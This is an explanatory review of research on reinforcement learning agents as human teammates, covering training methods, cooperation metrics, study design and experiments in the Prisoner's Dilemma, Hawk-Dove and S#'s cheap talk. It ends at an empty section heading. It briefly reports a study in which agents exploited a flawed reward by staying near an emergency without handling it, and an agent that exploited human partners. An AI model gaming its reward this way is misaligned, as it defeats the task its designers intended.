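# How reinforcement learning agents affect cooperation, trust and results in teams with people

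## Learning agents, human partners and how their effects are measured

In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. RL agents have beaten the best human players of Go and of several video games. A smaller body of research studies them as people's partners rather than opponents. The agent may be the other player in a two-person dilemma, a second cook in a simulated kitchen, the joint controller of a robot, an adviser to doctors in intensive care, or a planner that rearranges the ties within a group. Researchers then measure whether people cooperate more or less than they would with another person, whether they trust the agent, and whether the pair or group gets better results.

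There are fewer experiments on these questions than the amount of writing on human-AI teams would suggest. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) point out that research on such teams often relies on surveys, rule-based systems, or "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Results from those studies may not hold for an agent that learned its own way of playing, mainly because of how such an agent trains.

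### The learning loop

At each step the agent receives a description of the situation (the state), picks an action, and gets back a reward and a new state. The rule that turns states into actions is its policy, usually a neural network that gives a probability for each available action. The designer defines the reward, and the agent learns its policy from it. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two players drive animals into a pen. Their learning agents received a tiny penalty for every step, a reward for each penned animal and a penalty for each one that escaped, but no instructions about which animal to chase.

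Because an action now may pay off only later, the agent tries to maximise a sum of rewards over time, the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29. When there are several players, the return depends on all of them. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, write the aim of training for player i as

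maximise over πᵢ: E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ], where πᵢ and π₋ᵢ together produce the play

Here πᵢ is the agent's own policy, π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies, sₜ is the state, aₜ is the set of actions that all players take at step t, and E is the average over many games. The formula depends on the partners' policies, so a policy that is the best possible with one partner can be bad with another. Most of the problems between RL agents and people start with this dependence on the partner.

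One family of algorithms learns the value of actions. For each state s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return it will collect if it takes a now and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. If the estimate was 5, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best next action has an estimated value of 6, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the estimate rises. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to learn about alternatives. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) replaces the table of estimates, which would be impossibly large in most games, with a neural network trained on random samples of stored past steps.

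Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. After the agent plays a batch of games, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to a better return than expected and lowers the probability of the others. A single lucky batch can make the policy much worse. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the variant that both of these research groups used, reduces this risk by limiting how much each update can gain from changing an action's probability.

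Agents have to learn teamwork with simulated partners because training takes more steps than any panel of volunteers could complete. McDonald and Gonzalez trained their agents for 500 million steps, and bin Kamruddin and colleagues trained theirs for 150 million.

### Who the agent practises with

The easiest training partner to obtain is a copy of the agent itself. Training this way, called self-play, produces very strong teams of copies, but the copies also develop conventions that outsiders may not share. For example, two copies that must pass each other in a narrow corridor may settle on keeping left. They then never collide, and they never learn from their reward that keeping right would have worked as well. When one of them meets a person who keeps right, it has no experience of a partner doing so. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans* (2019) gives an example from the cooking game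 Overcooked, in which an agent that expects its partner to play optimally counts on the person to turn round and fetch an onion. When the person does not, the agent keeps walking towards its own goal and the two fail to coordinate. In the paper's experiments, self-play agents did very well with each other, but with a model of a human player they did significantly worse than agents that had trained for such a partner. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly.

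People bring their own conventions to a team. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured the effect of these conventions in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and may give only limited hints. They calculated exactly how often a played card would be expected to fail if the player relied only on the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Human pairs failed about 26 percentage points less often. The games came from a website whose regular players publish a system of conventions, so the difference would probably be smaller among casual players. Still, it gives some idea of how much a self-play agent can miss.

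One remedy is to train the agent with a human proxy, a model that stands in for a person. The proxy is normally a network that has learned from recorded games to predict what a human player would do next, which is called behavioural cloning. bin Kamruddin and colleagues instead wrote theirs by hand, as a few rules based on how people choose targets. Both methods require human data first, and the proxy will be wrong about people whose play the data do not cover. An agent's score with the proxy it trained on also overstates how well it works with people, so careful studies keep a separate human model for testing.

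The other common remedy is to train agents with varied partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues reported that agents from self-play overfit to their training partners. They trained an agent with a population of partners that differed in network design, random starting point and amount of experience, so that it could not rely on a single convention. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also uses training partners with different play styles and skill levels, and tests with a separate population. McDonald and Gonzalez created variety with a single network by randomly changing, from game to game, which jobs earned it extra reward. All three approaches aim for zero-shot coordination, meaning good play with a partner the agent has never met, without time to practise together.

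Experimenters usually freeze the agent when training ends. A frozen agent still reacts to its partner's moves, because they are part of the state, but it reacts the same way in the hundredth game as in the first, so any adaptation from one game to the next has to come from the person. An agent that keeps learning is more like a human colleague but much harder to study, because no two participants meet quite the same partner, and either side may be responsible if the score improves.

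### Two meanings of cooperation

In many of these tasks, all players receive one shared reward. In the cooking task of *NestRL* (2026), every player gets 10 points when anyone delivers a finished dish, and the ingredients are placed so that neither cook can complete a recipe alone. Neither player can gain at the other's expense, so poor results come from slowness or misunderstanding, and "cooperation" means coordinating actions with a partner.

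In a social dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. For example, two players might earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player gets nothing. Cooperating therefore means giving up a gain, and it is usually measured as the share of rounds in which both players cooperate. An agent rewarded only for its own payoff may learn to exploit a generous partner, which could not happen in the kitchen. Evidence that an agent coordinates well with people is therefore not evidence that it will lead them to cooperate when they could gain by defecting.

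A high score is weak evidence of cooperation, even when players share the reward, because one player may have done all the work. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) reports low interdependence between people and several highly rated agents, and concludes that task reward alone is not a reliable measure of cooperation.

### Behaviour, trust and results

Researchers measure effects on people in three ways, and the results often disagree. The most direct is to measure people's behaviour, such as how often they cooperate, how much they do and which jobs they take on. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams that included an AI. The mixed teams did worse, and the people in them made many more control movements, although the AI was about as active as a human teammate. The paper plausibly interprets the extra movements as people compensating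 for a partner they thought deficient, but a count of movements cannot show why people made them.

Researchers measure trust and preference mostly with questionnaires. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) had players rate the statement "I trusted the AI agent in making good decisions". People's choices, such as whether they follow the agent's advice or which of two partners they would rather have, are often more informative than ratings. The game score can't replace either measure. In a Hanabi experiment with 241 people, Siu, Peña and colleagues (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025) found that the final score was a worse predictor of which agents people liked than other properties of the agents, including how varied their actions were.

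The joint outcome is what the team produces, such as points, payoff or finished tasks. A good joint outcome can hide poor results for the human partner. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a person and an agent worked together to intercept targets. An agent that ignored its partner entirely gave the best team total when targets were scarce, while the people working with it had their worst individual results.

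The measured effect of an agent also depends on whether output is counted per team or per person. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), a field experiment on advertising work that did not use RL agents, compared teams of two people with teams of one person and an AI. The human pairs submitted about 7.6 advertisements per team and the mixed teams about 5.8. Per person, the mixed teams submitted 50% more, at 5.8 advertisements compared with 3.9.

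### Complementarity

To ask whether a mixed team is worth having, one can divide its result by that of the better alternative:

complementarity = mixed team ÷ the larger of (all-human team, all-AI team)

Suppose pairs of people score 10, pairs of agents 20, and mixed pairs 12. Complementarity is the mixed score divided by the better of the other two, here 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. Comparing the mixed pairs only with the pairs of people would correctly show a 20% improvement, but replacing the person with a second agent would raise the score to 20. A ratio above 1 means the mixed team beats both alternatives. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), on people working with language models, reports a case in which the combination scored 0.5338 and the better alternative 0.4842, a ratio of about 1.10. That comparison was not between whole teams, and the people in the "human-only" condition had an algorithm's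 recommendation.

Two copies of an RL agent trained by self-play share a convention that no person knows, so the all-AI score in the ratio is about as high as it could be. A low ratio then reflects the loss of that convention as well as any weakness in the person. The ratio also assumes that higher scores are better and that the scale has a true zero, so it makes no sense for completion times, or for payoffs that can be negative, unless they are converted first.

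### Designing the comparison

In a between-subject design, each participant meets only one kind of agent. Bin Kamruddin and colleagues randomly assigned 62 students to three kinds of partner, 22 to one and 20 to each of the others. Random assignment matters because if participants chose their own partners, keen gamers might all pick the same one, and the experimenters would then credit the agent with the gamers' skill. With groups of about 20, though, a few unusual players can still shift a group's average.

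In a within-subject design, each person plays with every agent. Comparing each person's results with their own removes differences in skill and allows smaller samples. But earlier games affect later ones, because people improve with practice, get bored, or carry habits from one partner to the next. McDonald and Gonzalez had 59 people repeatedly play a round with each of two agents, in random order, and say which they preferred. Random order spreads the effects of practice evenly across the agents but does not remove them. A few training rounds before the real trials also help.

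Training also involves chance, so two runs with identical settings can produce noticeably different agents. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played with each method tested, and for each method the experimenters randomly chose one of eight separately trained agents. A study of a single trained network provides evidence about that network, but rather little about the method used to train it.

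Measuring what an agent changes, rather than which of two agents is better, requires a baseline of human pairs doing the same task. Ideally, researchers randomly assign each participant a human or an agent partner. Instead, bin Kamruddin and colleagues took their human pairs from an earlier study of the same game. This design is weaker because the two sets of participants may have differed in other ways.

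Finally, researchers must decide what counts as one observation. Forty people who each play with a frozen agent provide forty independent results, because the agent carries nothing over from one person to the next. If the agent keeps learning from participant to participant, the results are no longer independent. If the same forty people play in pairs, there are only twenty independent results, since each partner's play shapes the other's. The loss is larger in studies of whole groups. N people in groups of m carry roughly as much information as N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent people, where ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. For 100 people in groups of ten with ρ = 0.3, that is 27. Treating them as 100 independent people would make the results look far more certain than they are, so the group has to be the unit of analysis.

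The same goes for repeated actions by one person. Fukushima and colleagues used a set of human-AI Hanabi games in which 228 people took part, but two of them made 53% of the human plays. The analysis therefore had to resample whole participants rather than single plays.

### What studies of human-AI teams find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or AI alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

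The average combines two opposite results. The combination did better than people alone, by 0.46, when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better. One experiment in the pool shows both results. On bird photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the figures were 73%, 55% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. This explanation fits the pattern, but the pooled data do not test it.

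Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this picture is too gloomy. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development led the work, which appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in October 2026, according to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026). They checked whether participants in the same 74 papers had any chance to learn, and found that mostly they had none. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials without practice, and participants were told the right answer afterwards in only 10 of the 74.

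Effects tended to be better in studies with such feedback (+0.12) than in those without it (−0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its output, with effects of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may therefore do harm when people cannot find out whether to believe them.

The evidence for the positive half of that result is weak. It consists of 24 effect sizes, the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero, and only four of the ten feedback studies included explanations. None of the pooled studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback.

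It is uncertain how far these findings apply to RL agents, which neither paper counts. Vaccaro and colleagues sorted the systems into shallow models, deep learning models and Wizard of Oz, with no category for RL. But in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Agents that act for themselves beside a person, such as a cook or a herder, can therefore make up only a few per cent of the pool. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded tasks that neither side can do alone, which include many of the games in RL research. Players of these games usually see their score, which is more feedback than 64 of the 74 studies gave, but a joint score does not show which partner was at fault.

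## Three learning algorithms in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove

*Understanding Human-AI Cooperation Through Game-Theory and Reinforcement Learning Models* (Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the choice of learning algorithm changes how much people and RL agents cooperate. In the study, 226 people each played either the Prisoner's Dilemma or Hawk-Dove with an agent that used one of three algorithms. Pairs with a DQN agent got clearly higher cooperation scores than the others. It is much less clear that the people in those pairs behaved differently, because the score combines the person's choices with the agent's.

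### The games and the design

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two arrested suspects either stays silent (cooperates) or confesses (defects). The first number in each cell is the person's payoff and the second is the agent's.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Person defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

With these numbers, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does, so the game is a social dilemma.

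In Hawk-Dove, each player either attacks or stays peaceful, and peace counts as cooperation.

| Hawk-Dove | Agent stays peaceful | Agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Person stays peaceful** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Person attacks** | 1, −1 | −2, −2 |

In Hawk-Dove, the best choice depends on the other player. Attacking a peaceful player earns 1 instead of 0, but giving way to an attacker loses 1, while fighting back loses 2. If the other player attacks half the time, both choices earn −0.5 on average, so two self-interested players could settle into attacking at random on half of their turns. Such players would never cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so game theory predicts more cooperation in Hawk-Dove from the payoffs alone.

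Crossing two games with three algorithms gives six conditions, and each participant took part in only one of them. Two of the algorithms, DQN and PPO, are those described above. The third, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG), is the basic policy gradient method without PPO's limit on each update. The researchers assigned participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk at random and ended up with these numbers:

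| | DQN | VPG | PPO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 43 | 27 | 33 | 103 |
| Hawk-Dove | 43 | 39 | 41 | 123 |

Participants saw the payoff table on the screen and played three games of ten turns, with the score reset for each game. Everyone received $1 for roughly ten minutes, regardless of their score. No one played with another person, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the agents made people more or less cooperative than a human partner would have.

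### The reported effects

On a cooperation score from 1 to 4, DQN pairs scored higher than VPG pairs and PPO pairs (p < 0.001 for both), while VPG and PPO pairs did not differ clearly (p = 0.075). Based on the test statistics, a randomly chosen DQN pair would outscore a randomly chosen VPG pair about 71% of the time and a PPO pair about 75%. The median score was significantly higher in Hawk-Dove (2.98) than in the Prisoner's Dilemma (2.7).

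Schelble and colleagues then fitted a regression to all the pairs:

predicted score = 2.46 + 0.47 (if DQN) + 0.09 (if VPG) + 0.33 (if Hawk-Dove)

The starting value, 2.46, is for a PPO agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The VPG term is indistinguishable from zero. The equation explains 21% of the variation between pairs (R² = 0.21).

The regression also assumes that DQN adds the same amount in both games, which is probably wrong. A separate analysis found a strong interaction between game and algorithm (F = 35.69, p < 0.001, η² = 0.25), which explains about as much of the variation as the whole regression does. The researchers advise caution about this test because the groups were unequal. They do not report the average score in each of the six conditions, so DQN may have helped somewhat in both games, or it may equally have added nearly a full point in one and nothing in the other.

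They attribute the difference between the games to "social and task framing", though they say they cannot be certain. But the games differed in both story and payoffs, so isolating the effect of framing would require telling two different stories about the same payoff table.

### What the cooperation score measures

After each turn the experimental platform recorded a number, and the cooperation score is the average of these numbers over all thirty turns.

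| Recorded number | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects | defects |
| 2 | defects | cooperates |
| 3 | cooperates | defects |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates |

Schelble and colleagues label the players A and B without stating which is the person. They ranked outcome 2 below outcome 3 because they rewarded the AI for "global performance", which would make it more willing than a person to cooperate. Outcome 2 must therefore be the turn on which only the AI cooperates.

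Let H be 1 when the person cooperates and 0 otherwise, and let A be the same for the agent. The recorded number is then 1 + 2H + A on every turn. Averaging over turns gives

score = 1 + 2h + a

where h is the person's cooperation rate and a is the agent's. This holds exactly, however strongly the two players respond to each other.

If people cooperate on half of their turns no matter which agent they meet, the score is 2 + a, which ranges from 2 with an agent that never cooperates to 3 with one that always does. That range is more than twice the DQN effect of 0.47. The effect could therefore mean that DQN agents cooperated 47 percentage points more often than PPO agents while people behaved the same with both. It could also mean that people cooperated about 24 points more often with DQN agents even though both kinds of agent behaved the same. If people matched their partner's behaviour, both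 rates would have risen by about 16 points.

People do not always match a cooperative partner. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played with a language model that cooperated in the first round of at least nine in ten games. Without chat, people cooperated in only 49% of rounds.

A single pair's score is ambiguous too. At the Prisoner's Dilemma median of 2.7, the person might have cooperated on 85% of turns with an agent that never did, or on 35% of turns with an agent that always did. Because the person's cooperation has double weight, the measure also rates a pair as more cooperative when the agent exploits the person than when the person exploits the agent. The score is 3 if the person always cooperates and the agent always defects, and 2 in the reverse case.

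The score also does not determine the joint outcome. In Hawk-Dove, a pair that alternates between peace and mutual attack scores 2.5 and together loses 2 points per turn. A pair whose members take turns attacking a peaceful partner has the same score but loses no points.

The server stored every move by both players, so anyone with the data could calculate h and a separately. The published results offer only one weak piece of evidence that people did not gradually adjust to their partners. Such adjustment should have widened the score differences between the algorithms over the three games, but the algorithms did not differ significantly in how their scores changed. However, people may have finished adjusting within the first few turns.

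### Does faster convergence explain the DQN result?

Schelble and colleagues suggest that DQN agents cooperated more because DQN converges better, meaning it settles more reliably on a stable policy. They did not test this explanation, and report neither learning curves nor the agents' own cooperation rates. Whether it is plausible depends on the agents' reward.

The researchers do not define "global performance". If it means the sum of both payoffs, the agent faced no dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the sum is −4 when both defect, −3 when one player cooperates and −2 when both do, so cooperating always earns the agent an extra point. A better learner would therefore cooperate more. An agent that had learned this perfectly would always cooperate, while one that had learned nothing would choose at random. If people behaved the same way with both agents, the agents' scores would differ by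 0.5, almost exactly the reported effect. In Hawk-Dove the sum is zero unless both attack, so an agent with a peaceful partner would earn the same whether or not it attacked. The algorithms could easily settle on different behaviour there, which might explain some of the interaction.

If each agent instead earned only its own payoff, convergence would give little reason to expect cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) notes that cooperative equilibria exist when the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated indefinitely, but that self-interested learners rarely reach them.

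Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that two Q-learning agents can move from always defecting to a policy called Pavlov, or win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the previous round. No cooperation emerged when the agents took random actions too often, at a rate of 0.2.

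Details of the training would therefore help a great deal, but Schelble and colleagues give few. They name the software, an open-source library called TensorForce, but do not report the number of training games, the training partner, the amount of exploration, whether the agents kept learning during the experiment, or how many agents they trained with each algorithm. If they trained only one per condition, the apparent advantage of DQN could be due to luck in a single training run.

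The same laboratory had described its training more fully for an emergency-response game in *Designing Human-Autonomy Teaming Experiments Through Reinforcement Learning* (Schelble, Canonico and colleagues, 2020). Three agents learned together by self-play for 200,000 iterations. An early version of the reward gave them points for keeping resources close to an emergency, so they did that without ever dealing with it. After a small change in the reward, the same algorithm produced teammates that behaved differently.

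The missing data are another problem. The researchers say the group sizes are uneven because they dropped incomplete records caused by participants' connection failures, but they do not report how many people started in each condition. Random assignment alone would often leave six groups about this uneven, so the sizes alone are not a concern. But if people were more likely to drop out when paired with an unpleasant or slow agent, those who remained would no longer be comparable across algorithms.

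### People against an imitator and an optimiser

Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) avoided the scoring problem in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* by reporting people's choices separately from the machine's. Their 1,847 online participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players earned 90 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 120 and the other player earned nothing. The points converted into money. After each round the game continued with a fixed probability δ of 0.4, 0.55 or 0.85, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Each participant played ten games and knew which of three kinds of opponent to expect.

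Some participants played against other people, while others played against an imitator, a program that reproduced human play. For each game, the imitator picked one participant from the human pairs and looked up what that person had done after the same sequence of moves. If the person had cooperated on three of four such occasions, the imitator cooperated with a probability of 75%. When there was no exact match, it matched only the previous round or, failing that, used other people's choices.

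The remaining participants faced an optimiser, an RL agent that had learned to maximise its own payoff by playing against the imitator. It used Expected SARSA, an algorithm closely related to Q-learning. Its update target uses the average value of the next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one, where Q-learning uses the value of the best action. The agent distinguished 17 situations: the opening round and the 16 combinations of both players' actions in the first and previous rounds.

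The probabilities of continuing lay on both sides of a threshold from game theory,

δ* = (g + l) ÷ (1 + g + l)

where g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are in units of what the players gain by cooperating together rather than defecting together, here 50 points. That gives g = 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, l = 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8 and δ* = 1.4 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.58. Above the threshold, the theory predicts that players will accept the risk of cooperating.

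The table gives the share of games that people opened by cooperating, leaving out each person's first three games.

| δ | With a person | With the imitator | With the optimiser | Optimiser's own opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 41% | 26% | 10% | always defects |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% | always defects |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% | always cooperates |

People cooperated 11 to 23 points less with the imitator than with the human players it copied. The imitator behaved roughly like those players, so the drop must come mainly from people knowing that their opponent was a machine, which the next section discusses. Part of the drop may be reasonable, because the machine's earnings went to nobody and participants may well have guessed this.

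At the two lower values of δ, playing against the optimiser then made people less cooperative. More than half of its opponents cooperated at the start of their first game, but that share fell sharply in the second game and was close to zero by the tenth. A combined score would not show this decline. Participants knew that this opponent maximised profits, so the label probably contributed, but it cannot easily explain a drop that came only after they had played.

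The 1-to-4 score can be misleading, as the opening moves at δ = 0.85 show. With the optimiser, h is 0.57 and a is 1, which gives a score of 3.14. With the imitator, h is 0.65 and a is about 0.77, which gives 3.07. The optimiser gets the higher score even though people cooperated with it no more often than with the imitator, and if anything less often.

At δ = 0.85, the optimiser earned 56 points per round against people, who earned 87 against it. The imitator earned 63 against people, even though the optimiser had earned the maximum in simulations against the imitator. This is probably because the optimiser's human proxy was based on people playing with other people. Those who knew they faced a machine cooperated less, and an agent that reliably opened with cooperation was easy to exploit.

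Together, a person and the optimiser still earned slightly more than two people did, 143 points per round compared with 139. At δ = 0.4, where games were shorter and the optimiser defected, they earned less than two people did, 84 points compared with 114.

### Q-learners and people in separate pairs

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test of the convergence explanation. It compares pairs of Q-learning agents with pairs of people in the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it doesn't test how agents affect people, because no person played with an agent. The human data came from 240 new participants and earlier laboratory studies. A lone defector earned 50, a lone cooperator 12 and two defectors 25 each, while the reward R for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48. The probability of another round took four values from 0.5 to 0.95, making twelve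 versions of the game.

Two agents trained together until neither had changed its policy for 100 million rounds, or until they reached a billion rounds. The researchers then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each version. With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the agents in all twelve versions, and the difference was significant in eight. With δ = 0.75 and R = 40, people cooperated 60% of the time and the agents 0.35%. In three versions the agents always defected.

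DQN adds a neural network to Q-learning, so these results do not apply to it directly. Still, they give reason to doubt that convergence by itself causes cooperation.

They also show that cooperation depends heavily on settings that Schelble and colleagues left out. With R = 40 and δ = 0.95, much more exploration during training raised the agents' cooperation from 55% to about 85%, slightly above the human rate. With the same R but δ = 0.9, it lowered cooperation from 39% to about 20%. When agents trained in groups of ten and regularly switched partners, as people do in laboratory experiments, cooperation stayed below 10% in all but the two most favourable versions. A ranking of algorithms under one set of settings could therefore easily change under another.

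People and agents also followed different rules for cooperating. People mostly used tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move) or grim trigger (cooperating until there is a defection). Agents that trained with a fixed partner often learned win-stay-lose-shift or an odder rule, win-shift-lose-shift, in which a player cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two agents using win-shift-lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

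Data from pairs of the same type cannot replace data from mixed pairs, as an example shows. Suppose a person plays tit-for-tat with a win-shift-lose-shift agent, and both start by cooperating. The agent then defects, and the person copies the defection. From there, they repeat a three-round cycle in which only the agent cooperates, then only the person, then neither, so they never cooperate at the same time again. With R = 48, each earns an average of 29 points per round in this cycle. Two win-shift-lose-shift agents would average 36.5 each, and two tit-for-tat players would average 48 each.

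## A learning algorithm that talks, and what happens when people know it is a machine

The Q-learning agents that Kasberger and colleagues studied played at least 100 million rounds before their policies settled. A person in an experiment plays perhaps fifty, so an agent must learn far faster to adapt to that person. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked for an algorithm that could. They ran 25 algorithms against one another in two-player games with two actions each, in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. S++ ranked first or second on all six performance measures at every match length. A generalised form of tit-for-tat, which does well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, had an average rank of about 15 because it does badly in many other games.

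### How S++ chooses a strategy

S++ learns quickly because it only has to find out which of a set of complete strategies works with its current partner. It computes these strategies, which the researchers call experts, from the rules of the game before play begins.

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. S++ looks for outcomes on which two players might agree by maximising a weighted sum,

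ω × own payoff + (1 − ω) × partner's payoff

for several values of ω between 0 and 1. With ω at 0.5, the best outcome is mutual cooperation. With ω at 0.9, it is 5 for S++ and 0 for the partner, and with ω at 0.1 it is the reverse. Alternating between two of these outcomes gives further compromises. If the players take turns to defect, for example, each averages 2.5.

S++ keeps five compromises and builds two experts from each. One plays its part of the compromise whatever the partner does. The other also punishes a partner who deviates, until the partner has earned less since the deviation than it would have earned by complying. Suppose the compromise is mutual cooperation and the partner defects, earning 5. S++ now defects too, which limits the partner to 1 per round. After one round of punishment, the partner has 6 points from two rounds, the same as if it had complied. After two rounds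 of punishment, it has 7 points instead of 9, so the punishment ends.

The other three of the 13 experts that S++ used with people include a cautious strategy that secures the best payoff S++ can guarantee itself, and a small RL algorithm that learns how the partner behaves and chooses the most profitable response.

During the game, S++ repeats four steps:

1. It calculates each expert's potential, ρ, the highest payoff per round that the expert could be expected to bring.
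2. It compares the potentials with its aspiration level, α, the payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable, and sets aside every expert with ρ below α.
3. It follows one of the remaining experts for m rounds. It tends to keep an expert whose payoffs meet the aspiration level and to try others when payoffs fall short.
4. It moves the aspiration level towards R, the average payoff it has just received:

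new α = λᵐ × old α + (1 − λᵐ) × R

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and m is 2, so that λᵐ is 0.81. If α starts at 3 and both players defect for two rounds, R is 1 and the new aspiration level is 0.81 × 3 + 0.19 × 1 = 2.62. This still rules out taking turns to defect, which has a potential of 2.5. After two more rounds of mutual defection, α falls to 0.81 × 2.62 + 0.19 × 1 = 2.31, and taking turns becomes an option.

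S++ thus aims for a high payoff for a while and then accepts a lower one. It has no built-in preference for fairness, since experts that aim for a payoff above 3 at the partner's expense also pass the test. When two copies of S++ played Chicken, which has the same structure as Hawk-Dove, each started with bullying strategies and switched to fair ones only when those failed.

In the first study with people, participants played four games, each lasting at least 50 rounds, with S++, another algorithm or each other. Two copies of S++ learned to cooperate with each other, but a person and S++ reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently.

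Because the games differed, Crandall and colleagues defined mutual cooperation in every game as the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player can guarantee 1, so mutual cooperation gives a product of (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4, while taking turns to defect gives (2.5 − 1) × (2.5 − 1) = 2.25. Unlike Schelble and colleagues' score, this measure does not count one-sided cooperation.

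### What talking adds

Crandall and colleagues then gave S++ the ability to send and answer cheap talk, and called the result S# ("S sharp"). At the start of each round, both players choose messages from a fixed list before seeing the other's. Adding this ability is fairly easy because the experts, unlike a neural network's weights, can be described in sentences. For example, "we both cooperate, and I will punish you if you don't" describes one of them exactly.

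Each expert has a table that matches events to messages. An expert that offers mutual cooperation and punishes deviations starts by stating the proposal and the threat. Its later messages praise a partner who complies and complain about one who does not. If the partner has profited from deviating, the expert announces the punishment, sends messages expressing pleasure while carrying it out, then declares forgiveness and renews the offer. If the partner repeatedly ignores its proposals, S# stops sending messages.

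The partner's messages also narrow the choice of experts. S# chooses only among those that fit the partner's latest proposal and whose potential reaches the aspiration level, α. If α is 2.8 and the partner proposes mutual cooperation, worth 3, the experts that aim for it qualify. If the partner proposes to take 5 and leave S# nothing, no expert qualifies, and S# chooses as it would have without the message. A partner could exploit this by proposing cooperation every round and then defecting. To limit the damage, the more often the partner breaks its proposals, the less often S# takes them into account.

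In the final study, 66 volunteers played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game through a computer interface that hid whether their partner was a person or S#. Without messages, S# is identical to S++. In that condition, neither pairs of people nor pairs of a person and S# cooperated often. With messages, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation doubled in both kinds of pair.

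S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and people sent more praise. But participants' ratings of S# and human partners did not differ significantly on intelligence, clarity of intentions or usefulness of messages, and participants thought S# was a person about as often as they thought a human partner was. With only 36 pairings of each type, the study could have missed moderate differences.

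Talk helped pairs of people as much as it helped pairs of a person and S#, bringing both to mutual cooperation sooner, so the benefit does not depend on anything special about a machine. The final study introduced sending messages and answering them together, so it can't separate their effects, but another game suggests that sending alone can help. In the Block Game, two players take turns picking from nine blocks, and do best if they alternate in getting the most valuable set. An early version of S# that sent messages but ignored replies still earned substantially more with people than when it sent none.

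### Why two machines did better than two people

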